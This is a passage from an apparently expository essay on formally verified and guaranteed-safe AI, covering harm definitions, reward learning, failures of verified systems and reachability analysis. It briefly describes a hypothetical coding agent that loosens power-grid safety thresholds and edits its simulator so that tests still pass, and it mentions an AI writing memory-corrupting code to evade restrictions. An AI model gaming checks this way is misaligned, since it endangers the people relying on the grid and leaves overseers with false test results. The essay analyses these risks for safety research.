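A specification at a higher level does not necessarily leave less to trust. An engineer at level 3 might have to defend one page about braking, while specification writers at level 7 would have to defend a claim about all human wishes, including those nobody has formed yet. Levels 5 and 6 also depend on whether people can understand long formal texts, which has to be tested by experiment.

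Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty, using the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the person who follows it, so the specification needs a very detailed world model. The specification could instead forbid advice that the chatbot believes to be harmful, but that requires a reliable way to read beliefs out of a neural network. Dalrymple and colleagues also accept that "harm" is vague and that people will keep disputing borderline cases.

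### A formal definition of harm

Some researchers have tried to define harm mathematically. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, start from a causal model, which is a set of variables with equations describing how some determine others. They give each outcome a utility between 0 and 1 for the person concerned, and they add a default utility d. An action harms the person if it meets two conditions:

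- the outcome's utility is below d;
- the action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

The harm is strict if, in addition, the alternative would not in fact have led to something worse.

Their main example is a self-driving car that detects a stationary car ahead on a highway and would hit it in 8 seconds. The self-driving car's driver, Bob, is allowed 10 seconds to take over after an alert, so the software steers into the safety fence and injures him. We can assign this outcome a utility of 0.5, a collision 0, and no injury 1.

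Bob would have fared worse without the swerve, so a simple comparison with what would otherwise have happened finds no harm. Beckers and colleagues use a subtler test of causation, which allows some facts to be held as they actually were. If we hold fixed that the car did not hit the stationary one and remove the swerve, Bob is unhurt, so the swerve caused a utility of 0.5 rather than 1. There are good reasons to allow this step. For example, if a man dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a cannonball would have killed him, most people still think the heart attack harmed him.

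With d = 1, the software harmed Bob. It did not strictly harm him, because doing nothing would have led to a utility of 0, and the manufacturer can argue that the harm was justified. Bob replies that the software could have alerted him and that he would have steered around the stationary car. If the model includes that option and Bob is right about his driving, the harm is strict. With d = 0.5, the software did not harm Bob, because his utility of 0.5 is not below d.

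Someone has to supply the equations, the list of options, the utilities and the default before the definition can be applied. Beckers and colleagues offer no general method for choosing the default, and they regard this flexibility as an advantage. For example, a customer who leaves no tip harms a waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but not in a European country where nobody expects one, even though the causal structure is the same in both places.

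*Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) uses a default action instead of a default utility. Beckers and colleagues object that, under this definition, a doctor who follows the guidelines does no harm even if the patient has a terrible allergic reaction to the drug, because following the guidelines is the natural default. Richens and colleagues answer that the rival definition counts some actions as harms that nobody would want to call harms. Each side can test its definition only against intuitions about cases. The definitions are still useful because they let Bob and the manufacturer see that they disagree about one option in the model, which is better to argue about than the word "harm".

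### Learning the specification from people

If people can't write down what they mean, a network might learn it from their judgements. In reward learning, people compare examples of behaviour, and a program trains the network to give higher scores to the behaviour they prefer. An engineer can then try to prove that the AI system scores well.

The proof, however, is about the learned function. Suppose that people label recordings of shuttle journeys as safe or unsafe, and that in every recording where someone got hurt, the shuttle also braked hard. The labels then fit both "avoid injuring people" and "avoid braking hard". More recordings of the same kind won't show which rule people meant, and a shuttle that learned the second might hit a pedestrian to avoid braking hard. Dalrymple and colleagues note that most sources of data leave this sort of ambiguity even with infinite data. They add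 that many of the methods are very sensitive to assumptions about how people's choices reflect their preferences, and that people usually can't read the learned function. The trusted base now contains the recordings, the people who labelled them, the fitting method and a second neural network.

A related method, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, treats the human and the AI as partners in a game with a shared goal that only the human knows. The AI has reason to keep asking and watching, so it can correct early mistakes about the goal. But a proof that the AI benefits the human still needs an assumption about how the human's behaviour reveals the goal.

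### Why small errors in a specification grow

A specification that is nearly right may be good enough for a system that doesn't exploit its gaps. Suppose a million shuttle designs satisfy the specification and 100 of them are dangerous to passengers. An engineer who picks one at random has a 1 in 10,000 chance of picking a dangerous one. A program that searches the same million designs for the one with the shortest journey time may well choose one of those 100, because braking as late and as hard as possible saves time.

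This is an instance of Goodhart's law: when people turn a measure into a target, it stops being a good measure. Dalrymple and colleagues conclude that a strong planner may need a highly accurate specification. They also require that a system be able to satisfy its specification completely, so that it gains nothing by seeking an ever higher score. That removes some of the pressure to exploit errors in the specification, but the shuttle will usually have another goal, such as speed, and will search for ways to achieve it at the edge of what the specification permits.

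*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves a theorem about this worry. A designer has a true reward function r\*, which scores outcomes, and gives the agent a proxy r̂. The agent knows its environment and picks whatever policy maximises r̂. In the paper's example, a coding agent runs software for a power grid and earns reward for fewer outages and for passing simulation tests. It loosens the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns and edits the simulator so that the tests still pass. The danger comes from the agent's competence, since an agent acting at random would be unlikely to get a code change accepted.

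The theorem gives a minimum for the information, in bits, that r̂ must carry about r\* if the result is to stay above a safety threshold V:

information ≥ (1/p) × D(V ‖ b).

Here p is a capable agent's best average chance of bringing about any particular outcome. The number b is roughly what the designer can expect from an agent that optimises an arbitrary goal. D measures how far V lies from b, and grows without limit as b approaches zero. In effect, the designer has to identify a safe outcome and then about 1/p alternatives, because most outcomes will turn out to be unattainable.

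Whether the minimum is prohibitive depends on the assumed numbers. With p at one in a million, V = 0.5 and b = 0.01, D is about 2.3 bits and the minimum is 2.3 million bits, which is less than 300 kilobytes. Marklund and colleagues reach a prohibitive total by assuming that one outcome may take terabytes to specify and that the designer needs millions or billions of outcomes.

The theorem also assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so an agent that learns it is bad to hit a pedestrian at noon learns nothing about hitting one a minute later. A second version lets the agent generalise perfectly within groups of similar outcomes but not between them. The bound has the same form, and Marklund and colleagues argue that the factor 1/p could remain just as large. The theorem further assumes that, given r\*, the proxy is independent of the environment. It therefore doesn't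 account for an engineer who knows the shuttle's route and can concentrate on the situations that arise there, so it seems a good warning about a very capable agent with an open-ended goal but a weak one about a shuttle.

### Young's impossibility claim

In *What is Harm?*, Young (2025) makes the broader claim that nobody can completely specify harm for any system where harm is defined outside the specification. The argument uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. Let O be the truth about harm, with entropy H(O), and let S be the specification (Young writes I). Young claims that the information O and S share, I(O; S), is always less than H(O) when H(O) is above zero. Young later summarizes this result in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* (2025), calling it a direct consequence of the data processing inequality and of O being external.

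The data processing inequality states that processing data can't add information about its source, which gives "at most" rather than "less than". For example, let O be the toss of a fair coin, which has an entropy of 1 bit, and let S be an accurate written record of the toss. The coin is external to the record, but they share the full bit. Getting a strict inequality requires assuming the conclusion, that the specification leaves something about harm undetermined.

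There is a version that does work. Let X be all the facts that the specification can use, so that its verdict S depends only on X. Then

I(O; S) ≤ I(O; X) = H(O) − H(O | X),

where H(O | X) is the uncertainty about harm that remains once the facts are known. Suppose that half of all situations involve harm, so that H(O) is 1 bit, and that informed judges split evenly over one situation in ten and agree about the rest. The remaining uncertainty is 0.1 bits, and no specification can capture more than 0.9. But this only puts a number on the judges' disagreement, which would limit a human decision-maker with the same facts just as much.

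Missing information does not always make a system unsafe. A specification that forbids every disputed situation as well as every clearly harmful one does not reproduce the judges' verdicts, but it permits nothing that any of them would call harm. In Young's inequality, excessive caution and excessive risk both count as lost information. The inequality therefore rules out a perfect copy of a disputed concept, which few people expected to be possible, but it leaves open whether a specification can be good enough to rely on.

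### Asking for less

Young's remedy is to limit what a machine can physically do, such as its speed, force and reach, by means that don't depend on its software. For example, a circuit breaker trips at a certain current whatever the software is doing. This is one good way to specify only narrow properties, because people agree on what "never faster than 8 m/s" means and an instrument can check it.

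Hart's account suggests that narrow rules work best when lawmakers can list the exceptions in advance. A flat rule against killing works because very few circumstances, such as self-defence, change anyone's mind about it. The precautions worth taking when driving vary too much to list, so the law requires reasonable care and lets courts decide later what that required. An engineer can formalise a rule with few exceptions with some confidence. But a speed limit does not protect a passenger who falls over, so the belief that the chosen rules cover the dangers that matter remains in the trusted base.

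Engineers can also specify the behavior of the whole system rather than its perception. Nobody can write a formula for which camera images contain a pedestrian, but engineers can easily write that the vehicle must keep a certain distance from every person. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend this for autonomous vehicles and describe a "rulebook" that ranks rules so that the more important one takes precedence when two conflict. The specification then covers the unclassified child. The difficulty moves into the world model, which now has to relate camera images to the positions of real people, and somebody still has to choose the ranking.

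A third approach is to use conservative conditions, which are sufficient for safety but stricter than necessary. A shuttle that travels at 1.5 m/s and brakes at 5 m/s² stops in just under a metre, and at that speed most of the questions about passengers and following traffic matter much less. Engineers can tolerate mistakes that make such a specification too strict. But whether the conditions are sufficient depends on what people mean by safety, so no proof can establish it. Strict conditions can also cause harm. Hart remarks that stopping to look and listen is almost no burden unless a man is bleeding to death on his way to hospital, and a shuttle limited to 1.5 m/s would be unsafe for that man.

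## How verified systems have failed through their assumptions and specifications

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) looked for bugs in three verified systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each keeps copies of the same data on several servers so that the service survives if one crashes, and each came with a machine-checked proof that clients would see consistent data. The researchers spent more than eight months reading the code, running it on deliberately unreliable networks and disks, and checking for bugs already known from other systems.

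They found 16 bugs. None was in the protocols, the rules by which the servers keep their copies in agreement, although these are notoriously hard to program. The bugs can be sorted by the assumption that failed:

| What the developers assumed | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Messages arrive complete, once and unaltered | 5 | A duplicated packet overwrites newer data with older data |
| The disk behaves predictably when something goes wrong | 3 | A server erases its old backup before it has saved the new one, then crashes |
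| Packets and memory are always large enough | 3 | A server that has missed many requests crashes the one helping it to catch up |
| The specification covers what users need | 2 | A server that carries out a request twice still passes |
| The verification tools report their own failures | 3 | The prover crashes and the build tool reports success |

The eleven bugs involving messages, disks and memory arose in the "shim", a thin layer of mostly unverified code between the verified program and the operating system. Verdi's shim, for instance, assumed that a single read from the network would return a client's whole request. When only part of the request had arrived, the server tried to decode that part and crashed. The proof relied on a world model that didn't match the real network.

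One of the crashes happened in code generated from the verified part. A function that lists the requests a lagging server has missed calls itself once per request, and each call uses memory. When a server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, the calls exhausted the memory and caused the crash. The proof of the function's correctness still held, because it did not cover memory use.

### Faults in the specification and around the verifier

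IronFleet's code recognises duplicate requests and ignores the extra copies. Networks can duplicate packets, and a counter that receives the same "add one" request twice should go up only once. But the specification did not require this behaviour. Fonseca and colleagues disabled it by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed verification.

The developers knew of the omission and did not consider it a bug. The specification required linearizability, which roughly means that the servers together behave like one server handling requests one at a time. The developers thought that this left the application to handle duplicates, while Fonseca and colleagues thought that applications would expect the system to protect them from duplicates. The two groups therefore disagreed about what linearizability covers, even though the term has a mathematical definition. The developers responded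 by adding a comment to the code.

The other specification bug was in a test program for Chapar. The program should have checked that anyone who sees the announcement of a new photo can also see the photo. Instead, it checked that the announcement wasn't empty, which could never fail because the program had already established that the announcement said "Uploaded".

The most alarming fault was in IronFleet's build tool. It searched the verifier's output for the line giving the number of errors and ignored everything after it. If the prover crashed, the crash message came after that line, so the tool missed it and accepted any program, even one that asserted a plain falsehood. A proof checker of a few hundred lines would not have prevented this, because the mistake was in the program that read the result.

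### What the proofs prevented

Fonseca and colleagues found no bugs in the verified protocols, which is good evidence for verification. They also reviewed a year of bug reports for four widely used systems without proofs. Of the 555 bugs, 12 were in the protocols, and each system had at least one protocol bug. Their explanation is that a verified component can violate its specification only if the programmer makes a mistake and the specification or verifier has a matching gap that hides it.

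They warn against comparing total bug counts, since the unverified systems are much larger and have far more users. Protocols account for only about 2 per cent of the 555 bugs. Storage and management tools account for 390, and the verified prototypes had little of either.

A formal specification helps less when the program that follows it has no proof. Raft, the protocol that Verdi implements, has a formal specification, and many programmers have written their own versions. Antithesis' *finding bugs in raft implementations* describes faults in these versions. Antithesis sells software testing, so it has an interest in finding faults, but it also says that programs written without the specification would be far worse. It adds that code is only as reliable as the assumptions of whoever writes it, whether a person or a language model. An AI that could write both a server and its proof would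 remove the unverified step from specification to code, but somebody would still have to tell it how real networks lose and duplicate packets.

### Random tests of a verified compiler

A compiler translates human-readable code into instructions for a processor. If the translation is wrong, a proof about the original program may not hold for the instructions that run. CompCert is a C compiler with a proof that its translation preserves the program's meaning.

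In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues tested CompCert and ten other compilers with Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. Each program has only one correct result, so if it gives different results when compiled by two compilers, at least one compiler is wrong. Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid program and silently mistranslated another.

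Researchers found six silent mistranslations in the CompCert C compiler, all in the front end, the unverified part that reads the C text and prepares it for the verified part. One test function checks whether −1 is less than or equal to a value that can only be 0 or 1. This is always true, but the translated program returned false, which is the result of treating −1 as an unsigned number (4,294,967,295 in 32 bits). The verified part had correctly translated the front end's incorrect output.

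Two more bugs came from the description of the PowerPC processor that the proof relied on. CompCert produced an instruction that reserved 44,432 bytes of memory, but the instruction stores this number in 16 bits and cannot go beyond 32,768. The processor model left out this limit because CompCert's developers assumed that the assembler, the next program in the chain, would reject numbers that were too large. That assumption was part of the trusted base. It held in this case, so the error did not go unnoticed. Yang and colleagues also found a handful of crashes.

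The developers responded by extending the proof to more of the front end. Csmith then tested the early 2011 version for about six years of processor time and found no mistranslation. It also never found an error in CompCert's optimiser, the middle stage, though it found errors in that stage of all the other compilers. Csmith's programs contained no floating-point numbers, text strings or recursion, so the tests can't support claims about those features. But the tests did run the same programs through verified and unverified compilers, and CompCert did much better.

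### The Warsaw landing

On 14 September 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 ran off the end of a runway in Warsaw. The specification for its braking logic relied on a false assumption about the world. The logic seems to have worked as its designers intended, and the official investigation did not attribute the accident to a coding error.

To help it stop, an aircraft needs thrust reversers and spoilers, which are panels that rise from the wings and destroy their lift. Both are dangerous in flight, so the computer must release them only on the ground. It cannot detect directly that the aircraft is on the ground, so the designers chose signs it could measure. The spoilers required either weight on both main landing-gear legs or wheels on both sides turning at a speed equivalent to at least 72 knots. The reversers required weight on both legs. The wheel brakes had a separate condition that also required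 turning wheels.

The Warsaw tower had warned the crew of wind shear, a sudden change in the wind, so they added speed. According to *Engineering Analysis of the Landing Sequence* (Leyman, 1996), the aircraft came in at 159 knots with a tailwind of about 15 knots. Its right wheels touched the runway first, 770 m from the threshold, while the crew held the left wing up, as was company practice in a crosswind.

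A landing-gear leg counted as loaded only once it carried 6.3 tonnes, so the two together needed 12.6 tonnes. At 149 knots the wings were still holding up 49.5 tonnes, and only 9.3 tonnes rested on the ground. Leyman calculates that braking would have started about four seconds late even if both sides had come down together. The tyres were also sliding on about 3 mm of water, so the wheels did not spin up, and both signs of a landing were missing while the aircraft was running along the ground.

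The left wheels came down nine seconds after the right ones, 1,525 m from the threshold. According to *Extracts from the Warsaw Accident Report*, the left leg had not been compressed enough until then for the aircraft's computer to register the landing. The spoilers and reversers then began working, and the wheel brakes followed about four seconds later. By then the aircraft had used more than half of the 2,800 m runway. It left the far end at 72 knots and struck an embankment. Of the 70 people on board, a pilot and a passenger died.

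A proof that the software implemented the designers' rule would have been possible but would have changed nothing. The rule protected well against spoilers opening in the air, but it did not ensure that an aircraft on the runway could brake, because that also required assuming that the wheels are loaded or turning after landing.

It is less clear how much the rule was to blame for the accident. Leyman estimates that without the delay, all else unchanged, the aircraft would have stopped in 2,745 m, just short of the end of the runway. But without the sliding tyres it would have needed around 2,350 m, and if the crew had kept to the speed and tailwind limits in the airline's manual, 2,225 m. Leyman concludes that the crew's decisions, the design and the conditions were all potential causes, and that it isn't useful to single one out.

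### A Wi-Fi handshake that was proved secure

The Wi-Fi security standard WPA2 uses a "four-way handshake", an exchange of four messages in which a device and an access point show that they both know the network's password and agree on a fresh encryption key. A proof established that an attacker could not learn the key or impersonate either side. Despite this proof, the Belgian security researchers Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens broke the encryption in 2017.

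When the third message arrives, the device installs the key and replies with the fourth. If the reply is lost, the access point resends the third message and the device installs the same key again, which resets the counter that numbers its encrypted packets. An attacker positioned between the two can force this by blocking the fourth message.

The counter matters because the device encrypts each packet by combining it with a stream of bits computed from the key and the packet's number. If the number repeats, so does the stream. Write p₁ and p₂ for two messages, k for the repeated stream and ⊕ for the operation that combines bits. An eavesdropper who combines the two encrypted packets gets

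(p₁ ⊕ k) ⊕ (p₂ ⊕ k) = p₁ ⊕ p₂.

The stream has cancelled out. Anyone who knows or can guess the first message, perhaps a standard web request, can now read the second.

The attacker never learns the key or impersonates anyone, so the theorem remains true during the attack. The proof's model of the handshake did not describe when or how many times a device installs the key. The specification required the key to stay secret, but did not cover the secrecy of the messages, which was what users needed. Closing the gap required a further rule that a device must not reinstall a key already in use.

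### Memory that changes without a write

Almost every proof about software assumes that reading a memory address returns the value most recently written to it. Ordinary memory chips store each bit as a small electric charge, in rows packed closely together. Reading one row repeatedly can make charge leak from neighbouring rows, and if enough leaks before the chip next refreshes them, bits in those rows flip. Researchers demonstrated this effect, called Rowhammer, in ordinary chips in 2014.

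The following year, security researchers at Google showed how to use it to take over a computer. An attacker's program only has to read memory it is allowed to read. If this flips the right bit in the table that records which program may use which memory, the program gains access to all of the computer's memory. An operating system proven to keep programs from interfering with one another is also vulnerable unless the hardware prevents the flips, because the proof assumes that memory works.

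An ε estimated from years of ordinary use would not cover this attack, because the attacker writes the program to cause memory errors. An AI system that searches for ways around a restriction could write such a program too.

### Drones that withstood attack

The best-known evidence on the other side comes from HACMS, a programme run by DARPA, the American defence department's research agency. It aimed to build vehicles whose software attackers could not break into, and its test vehicles included a small quadcopter and an unmanned Boeing helicopter. The engineers rewrote critical software with proofs and ran parts of it on seL4, an operating system kernel with a proof that it keeps programs separate.

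A red team, a group of experts hired to attack a system, then tried to break in. On the helicopter, the engineers gave the team control of one of the less critical programs on board, but the team could not use it to reach the software that flew the aircraft.

The red team's attack was a severe test of the property the proofs covered, and passing it is substantial evidence that the property held. It is weaker evidence about proofs in general, because the engineers had also redesigned the systems so that critical and less critical software had little contact, which would help even without a proof. The red team was also looking for ways to break in, so its failure does not show whether the helicopter's model of wind or of its own sensors was right.

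### How many software accidents begin with requirements

Leveson, an MIT professor who studies accidents in complex systems, has long argued that most software-related accidents come from errors in the requirements or from conditions that differ from those assumed, rather than from code that fails to meet its requirements. People often repeat a stronger claim, that nearly all software-related accidents have these causes. If that were true, proofs that code meets its requirements would prevent very few accidents.

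The study most often cited in support is Lutz (1993), *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems*. Lutz classified errors that engineers had found during integration and system testing of the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft. She counted an error as safety-related if it could have significant or catastrophic effects, and found 87 such errors on Voyager and 122 on Galileo. For each one, she asked what was wrong with the program, what human mistake had led to it, and what in the development process had made that mistake likely.

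In about half of the safety-related errors (52 per cent on Voyager and 47 per cent on Galileo), the software had a function but performed it wrongly. In others, it used a wrong value for a limit, interacted wrongly with another component, or lacked a necessary operation, such as a check that incoming data were reasonable. The main human cause of the interaction errors was poor communication between teams, often between programmers and the systems engineers who knew the hardware. The main human cause of the other errors was failure to recognise or understand a requirement, and in nearly half of those cases the requirement was missing.

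These findings fit Leveson's claim but do not establish it. The engineers caught the errors in testing, so none had yet caused an accident. The errors also include many cases where a programmer misunderstood an existing requirement. Trying to prove that the code met the written requirement could have exposed those. Lutz recommended adding formal specifications to the ones in ordinary language.

NASA (2023) is a better check because it examined 55 high-impact software failures from aerospace history. Missing code, which includes missing requirements and an inability to handle unanticipated situations, caused 22 of them (40 per cent). Only about ten (18 per cent) fell within the software discipline. "Nearly all" therefore looks too strong for the share caused by requirements errors. Counting every failure outside the software discipline as a requirements error, which is generous, gives 82 per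 cent, and counting only missing code gives less than half.

The evidence about accidents is also weaker than it looks. Leveson reviewed spacecraft accidents and found that several official investigations implicated the software but never examined how it was developed. Without that information, nobody can tell whether a programmer misread a sound requirement or correctly followed a bad one.

Requirements failures are also hard to define, because after almost any accident somebody can write down a requirement that would have prevented it and call it missing. The Warsaw accident could be attributed to a bad braking rule, excessive speed or a flooded runway, depending on who classifies it. It still seems right to make a moderate version of Leveson's claim, that requirements and assumptions are a large source of serious software failures.

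### Why nobody can turn these cases into a failure rate

Fonseca and colleagues found 16 bugs in three systems containing about 108,000 lines between them, or one for every 6,750 lines. But the number of bugs found depends on how long people looked, and it is a poor guide to how often a system will fail. The crash from exhausted memory occurs only when a server has missed half a million requests, which may never happen, while a bug triggered by duplicate packets can occur often, since networks duplicate packets all the time.

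The cases above can't show how often verified systems fail. Calculating a failure rate would require a list of verified systems in use, the hours each has run and every failure in that time. People know about the Wi-Fi handshake because somebody broke it, but nobody has a reason to write a paper about a verified program that has run for ten years without failing. The three distributed systems were research prototypes, and the researchers who studied them caution against generalising from so few.

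There is also no fair comparison between verification and other ways of making software reliable. In a mailing-list post about the Fonseca study, *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Jones (2017) objected that comparing verified systems with unverified ones proves little, and asked which technique produces the most reliable software for the same resources. A team that put the same resources into testing its protocols as the IronFleet developers put into proving theirs might have found most of the same bugs, but the study was not designed to test whether it would.

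## Over-approximating the dynamics in reachability proofs

The shuttle's guarantee still holds if full braking is somewhat weaker than 5 m/s². From 10 m/s, with braking rate a, the shuttle stops within 20 m as long as 5 + 50/a ≤ 20. This is true whenever a is at least 3.34 m/s², the rate at which the shuttle stops in 19.97 m. An engineer can therefore replace "full braking slows the shuttle at 5 m/s²" in the world model with "full braking slows the shuttle at 3.34 m/s² or more", and the proof still works.

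The new sentence is much easier to defend. The old one was almost certainly false, since no real brakes deliver exactly 5 m/s², and worn pads or a damp road would increase the error. The new one stays true unless the friction coefficient falls below about 0.34. The old sentence implies the new one, because 5 is more than 3.34, so the change cannot add anything to the trusted base.

This is a small case of over-approximation, because the model allows everything the real brakes can do, and more. In their definition of guaranteed safe AI, Dalrymple and colleagues ask modellers to do this wherever feasible. A school formula is enough for a shuttle braking in a straight line. Most systems have no such formula, so a program has to work out, step by step, every state the system could reach. Engineers call this reachability analysis, and the collection of states is the reachable set.

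### From one predicted state to a set of states

An ordinary simulation takes one state and computes the next. Reachability analysis uses a rule that gives a set of possible next states:

x(k+1) ∈ A·x(k) ⊕ B·U ⊕ W.

x(k) is the state after k steps (for the shuttle, its position and speed). The matrix A describes how the state changes by itself, U is the set of commands the controller might give, and B describes their effect. W is the set of all disturbances the modeller allows in one step, not the actual world as in W ⊨ M. ⊕ means adding every member of one set to every member of the other, so [1, 2] ⊕ [0, 3] is [1, 5].

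A program then works as follows:

1. Start with the set of all possible starting states.
2. Apply A to the whole set, then add B·U and W.
3. Enclose the result in a simple shape.
4. Check that the shape does not touch the unsafe region.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the time is up.

Suppose the shuttle's brakes begin to act 5 m after it detects the obstacle, and the program uses steps of 0.1 s. U contains only full braking, with a nominal rate of 5 m/s². W allows the actual rate to vary from step to step by up to 1.66 m/s² either side of this, so it is always between 3.34 and 6.66 m/s². After ten steps, the speed is between 3.34 and 6.66 m/s and the position is between 11.67 and 13.33 m. After thirty steps, the position is between 5.03 and 19.97 m and no speed in the set is above zero, so every shuttle in the set has stopped in time.

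The figure of 5.03 m comes from a shuttle that brakes at 6.66 m/s² for three seconds, so that it stops and then backs up, reaching almost 10 m/s in reverse. Real brakes can't do that, but the linear equation allows it. These impossible states do no harm here because they are well short of the obstacle. An over-approximation can contain any number of impossible states, provided that it also contains every state that can really occur and that none of the impossible ones are unsafe.

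Checking only every tenth of a second could miss a collision, since the shuttle can travel up to a metre between checks. *Set Propagation Techniques for Reachability Analysis* (Althoff, Frehse and Girard, 2021) describes a standard remedy. The program encloses the starting set and the set one step later in a single convex shape, widens that shape to allow for curved paths between the two, and propagates it instead.

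### The soundness theorem and its premise

The program computes sets R(0), R(1), …, R(N), where each R(k+1) contains A·R(k) ⊕ B·U ⊕ W. If the system starts in R(0), every command lies in U, and every disturbance lies in W, the soundness theorem guarantees that x(k) lies in R(k) at every step. If, in addition, none of these sets overlaps the unsafe region, the system stays outside it at every step.

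The proof is by induction. The starting state is in R(0) by assumption. If x(k) is in R(k), then x(k+1) is A·x(k) plus a member of B·U plus a member of W, and R(k+1) contains all such sums.

The real disturbance at step k is whatever remains after subtracting the prediction from what happened:

w(k) = x(k+1) − A·x(k) − B·u(k).

With this definition, the equation x(k+1) = A·x(k) + B·u(k) + w(k) always holds. The only empirical claim about the dynamics is that w(k) stays in W. Engineers usually estimate W from recorded measurements, but the proof assumes that W is correct. People must also trust that the system starts in R(0) and that the state includes everything the specification is about. A proof can show whether the commands stay in U, since that depends on the controller.

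W limits the size of a disturbance, whatever its cause. For example, a 10 per cent downhill slope reduces a shuttle's braking rate by about 1 m/s², from 5 m/s² on level ground to about 4 m/s². The proof covers this case even if the modeller never thought about hills.

*Scalable Reachability Analysis of Linear Continuous Systems with Property-Driven Time-Step Adaptation* (Bjørn, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) explains that no program can compute the exact reachable set except for simple classes of system, so tools compute a larger set that contains it. If the larger set is safe, so is the exact one. If the larger set touches the unsafe region, the check fails, but the failure alone doesn't establish whether the system is dangerous or the enclosure is just too loose.

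### Paying for ice

Braking on ice falls outside the range that the shuttle's W allows. If ice cuts braking to 2 m/s², the shuttle needs 30 m to stop and hits an obstacle it detected 20 m ahead. The theorem is still true, but it doesn't apply on that road because its premise about braking is false there.

The engineers can extend W to include ice, but then they must slow the shuttle to 8 m/s, as they would for the passengers. Solving 0.5v + v²/(2a) = 20 for v gives the highest speed for each assumption about the brakes:

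| Weakest braking in the model | Friction this requires | Highest speed that allows a stop within 20 m |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s² | 0.51 | 11.8 m/s |
| 3.34 m/s² | 0.34 | 10.0 m/s |
| 2 m/s² | 0.20 | 8.0 m/s |
| 1 m/s² | 0.10 | 5.8 m/s |
| 0.5 m/s² | 0.05 | 4.2 m/s |

If the model includes the possibility that the shuttle cannot brake at all, the shuttle is provably safe only when parked. Going down the table, the proofs rely on weaker assumptions, but the shuttle becomes less useful. Reducing its speed from 10 to 8 m/s lengthens a ten-minute ride to twelve and a half minutes, in July as well as in January.

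The owners could slow the shuttle only when a thermometer shows that the road may be icy. That would restore the summer timetable, but the guarantee would then depend on the thermometer and on a rule about when roads freeze. Whether this is a good exchange depends on how reliable both are.

### Sets that grow because of their enclosures

The enclosing shape in step 3 is often a zonotope. It consists of a centre c and a list of vectors g₁, …, gₚ, called generators, and contains every point

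c + α₁g₁ + … + αₚgₚ, with each αᵢ between −1 and 1.

In two dimensions, a zonotope is a polygon whose opposite sides are parallel. Zonotopes suit the method because both operations in step 2 are easy to perform on them. To apply a matrix, the program multiplies the centre and each generator by it. To add two zonotopes, it adds their centres and joins their lists of generators. For general polytopes, Althoff and colleagues report that the computation needed for addition grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

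Joining lists makes them longer. The shuttle's zonotope gains one generator per step and has only thirty by the end, but the list for a system with hundreds of variables and thousands of steps would fill the computer's memory. Programs therefore shorten the list from time to time. According to *Ellipsotopes* (2021), they most commonly enclose some of the generators in a box and use the box's sides as new generators.

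The box is larger than the set it encloses, and the excess can multiply. Suppose a system rotates a square of possible states by 45° at every step, and the program encloses the rotated square in an upright one. Each new square has to be √2 times as wide as the last, so after ten steps the enclosure is 32 times as wide as the original, although the true set has rotated without growing. This is called the wrapping effect. Shorter steps require more enclosures, and Althoff and colleagues warn that once a program simplifies its shapes at every step, shortening the steps can generally no longer make the error arbitrarily small.

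If a linear system's equations do not change over time, the program can propagate the starting set and the newest disturbance separately, and keep a running total of the earlier disturbances. Because it never multiplies this total by a matrix, it can avoid repeated boxing. To reduce computation further, Bjørn and colleagues' program tries a long time step and halves it only if the safety check fails. On an ordinary desktop computer, it proved a property of a model with 578 variables in 2.6 s, while two older algorithms needed 123 s and 688 s. On another model, with 270 variables, one of the older algorithms produced sets too wide to prove a property that does hold.

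### Nonlinear equations and neural networks

Few real systems are exactly linear. Air resistance, for example, grows with the square of speed. Suppose that it slows the shuttle by 0.001v² m/s². Around a speed of 8 m/s, one can rewrite this as

0.064 + 0.016(v − 8) + 0.001(v − 8)².

The first two terms are linear, and the last is the remainder. If the speed is between 6 and 10 m/s, the remainder is between 0 and 0.004. The program keeps the linear part and adds the interval [0, 0.004] to the disturbances. In general, it bounds the remainder using the second derivatives of the equation over the current set. Adding the remainder's bounds makes the reachable set larger but requires no new assumption, since they follow from the equation. If the equation is wrong, W has to be wide enough to cover the error.

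The remainder grows with the square of the set's width, so doubling the width can quadruple the remainder. A larger remainder widens the next set, which increases the remainder again, and within a few steps the set can become too wide to be useful. Programs limit this growth by splitting the starting set into small pieces and analysing each separately, or by using curved shapes that fit the true set more closely. But splitting the range of each of six variables in half gives 64 pieces, and splitting each into ten gives a million.

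A neural controller adds another source of excess, because the program has to bound the network's output over the whole current set each time the network acts. A common type of neuron computes max(0, z), where z is its input. If z is between −1 and 1, the output is always within ¼ of the line z/2 + ¼, so the program can replace the neuron with that line and one extra generator of size ¼. Doing the same for every neuron whose input could be either negative or positive gives an enclosure of the whole network.

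This enclosure also preserves some of the connection between states and commands. Suppose a network brakes hard near an obstacle and gently far from it. A program that kept only the range of possible commands would have to consider a shuttle braking gently near the obstacle, and would probably fail to prove anything. *ReachNN* (2019) describes an early method that over-approximates the network at each control step, and notes that the exact problem is undecidable, meaning that no program can solve every case.

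### What current tools can prove

Every year, the developers of reachability tools run them on the same problems in a friendly competition. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) gives the latest results for systems with neural controllers. Four tools ran on the same 64-core server, with 12 benchmarks to choose from. The table shows how long three of the tools took to prove that a system met its specification.

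| System | State variables | Network's hidden layers | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car following another car | 6 | 5 of 20 neurons | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.5 s |
| Simple model of a steered car | 4 | 1 of 500 | 8.0 s | 10.5 s | 7.1 s |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle, standard training | 4 | 2 of 64 | 412 s | 135 s | No proof |
| The same robot, robust training | 4 | 2 of 64 | 2.3 s | 22.5 s | 7.6 s |
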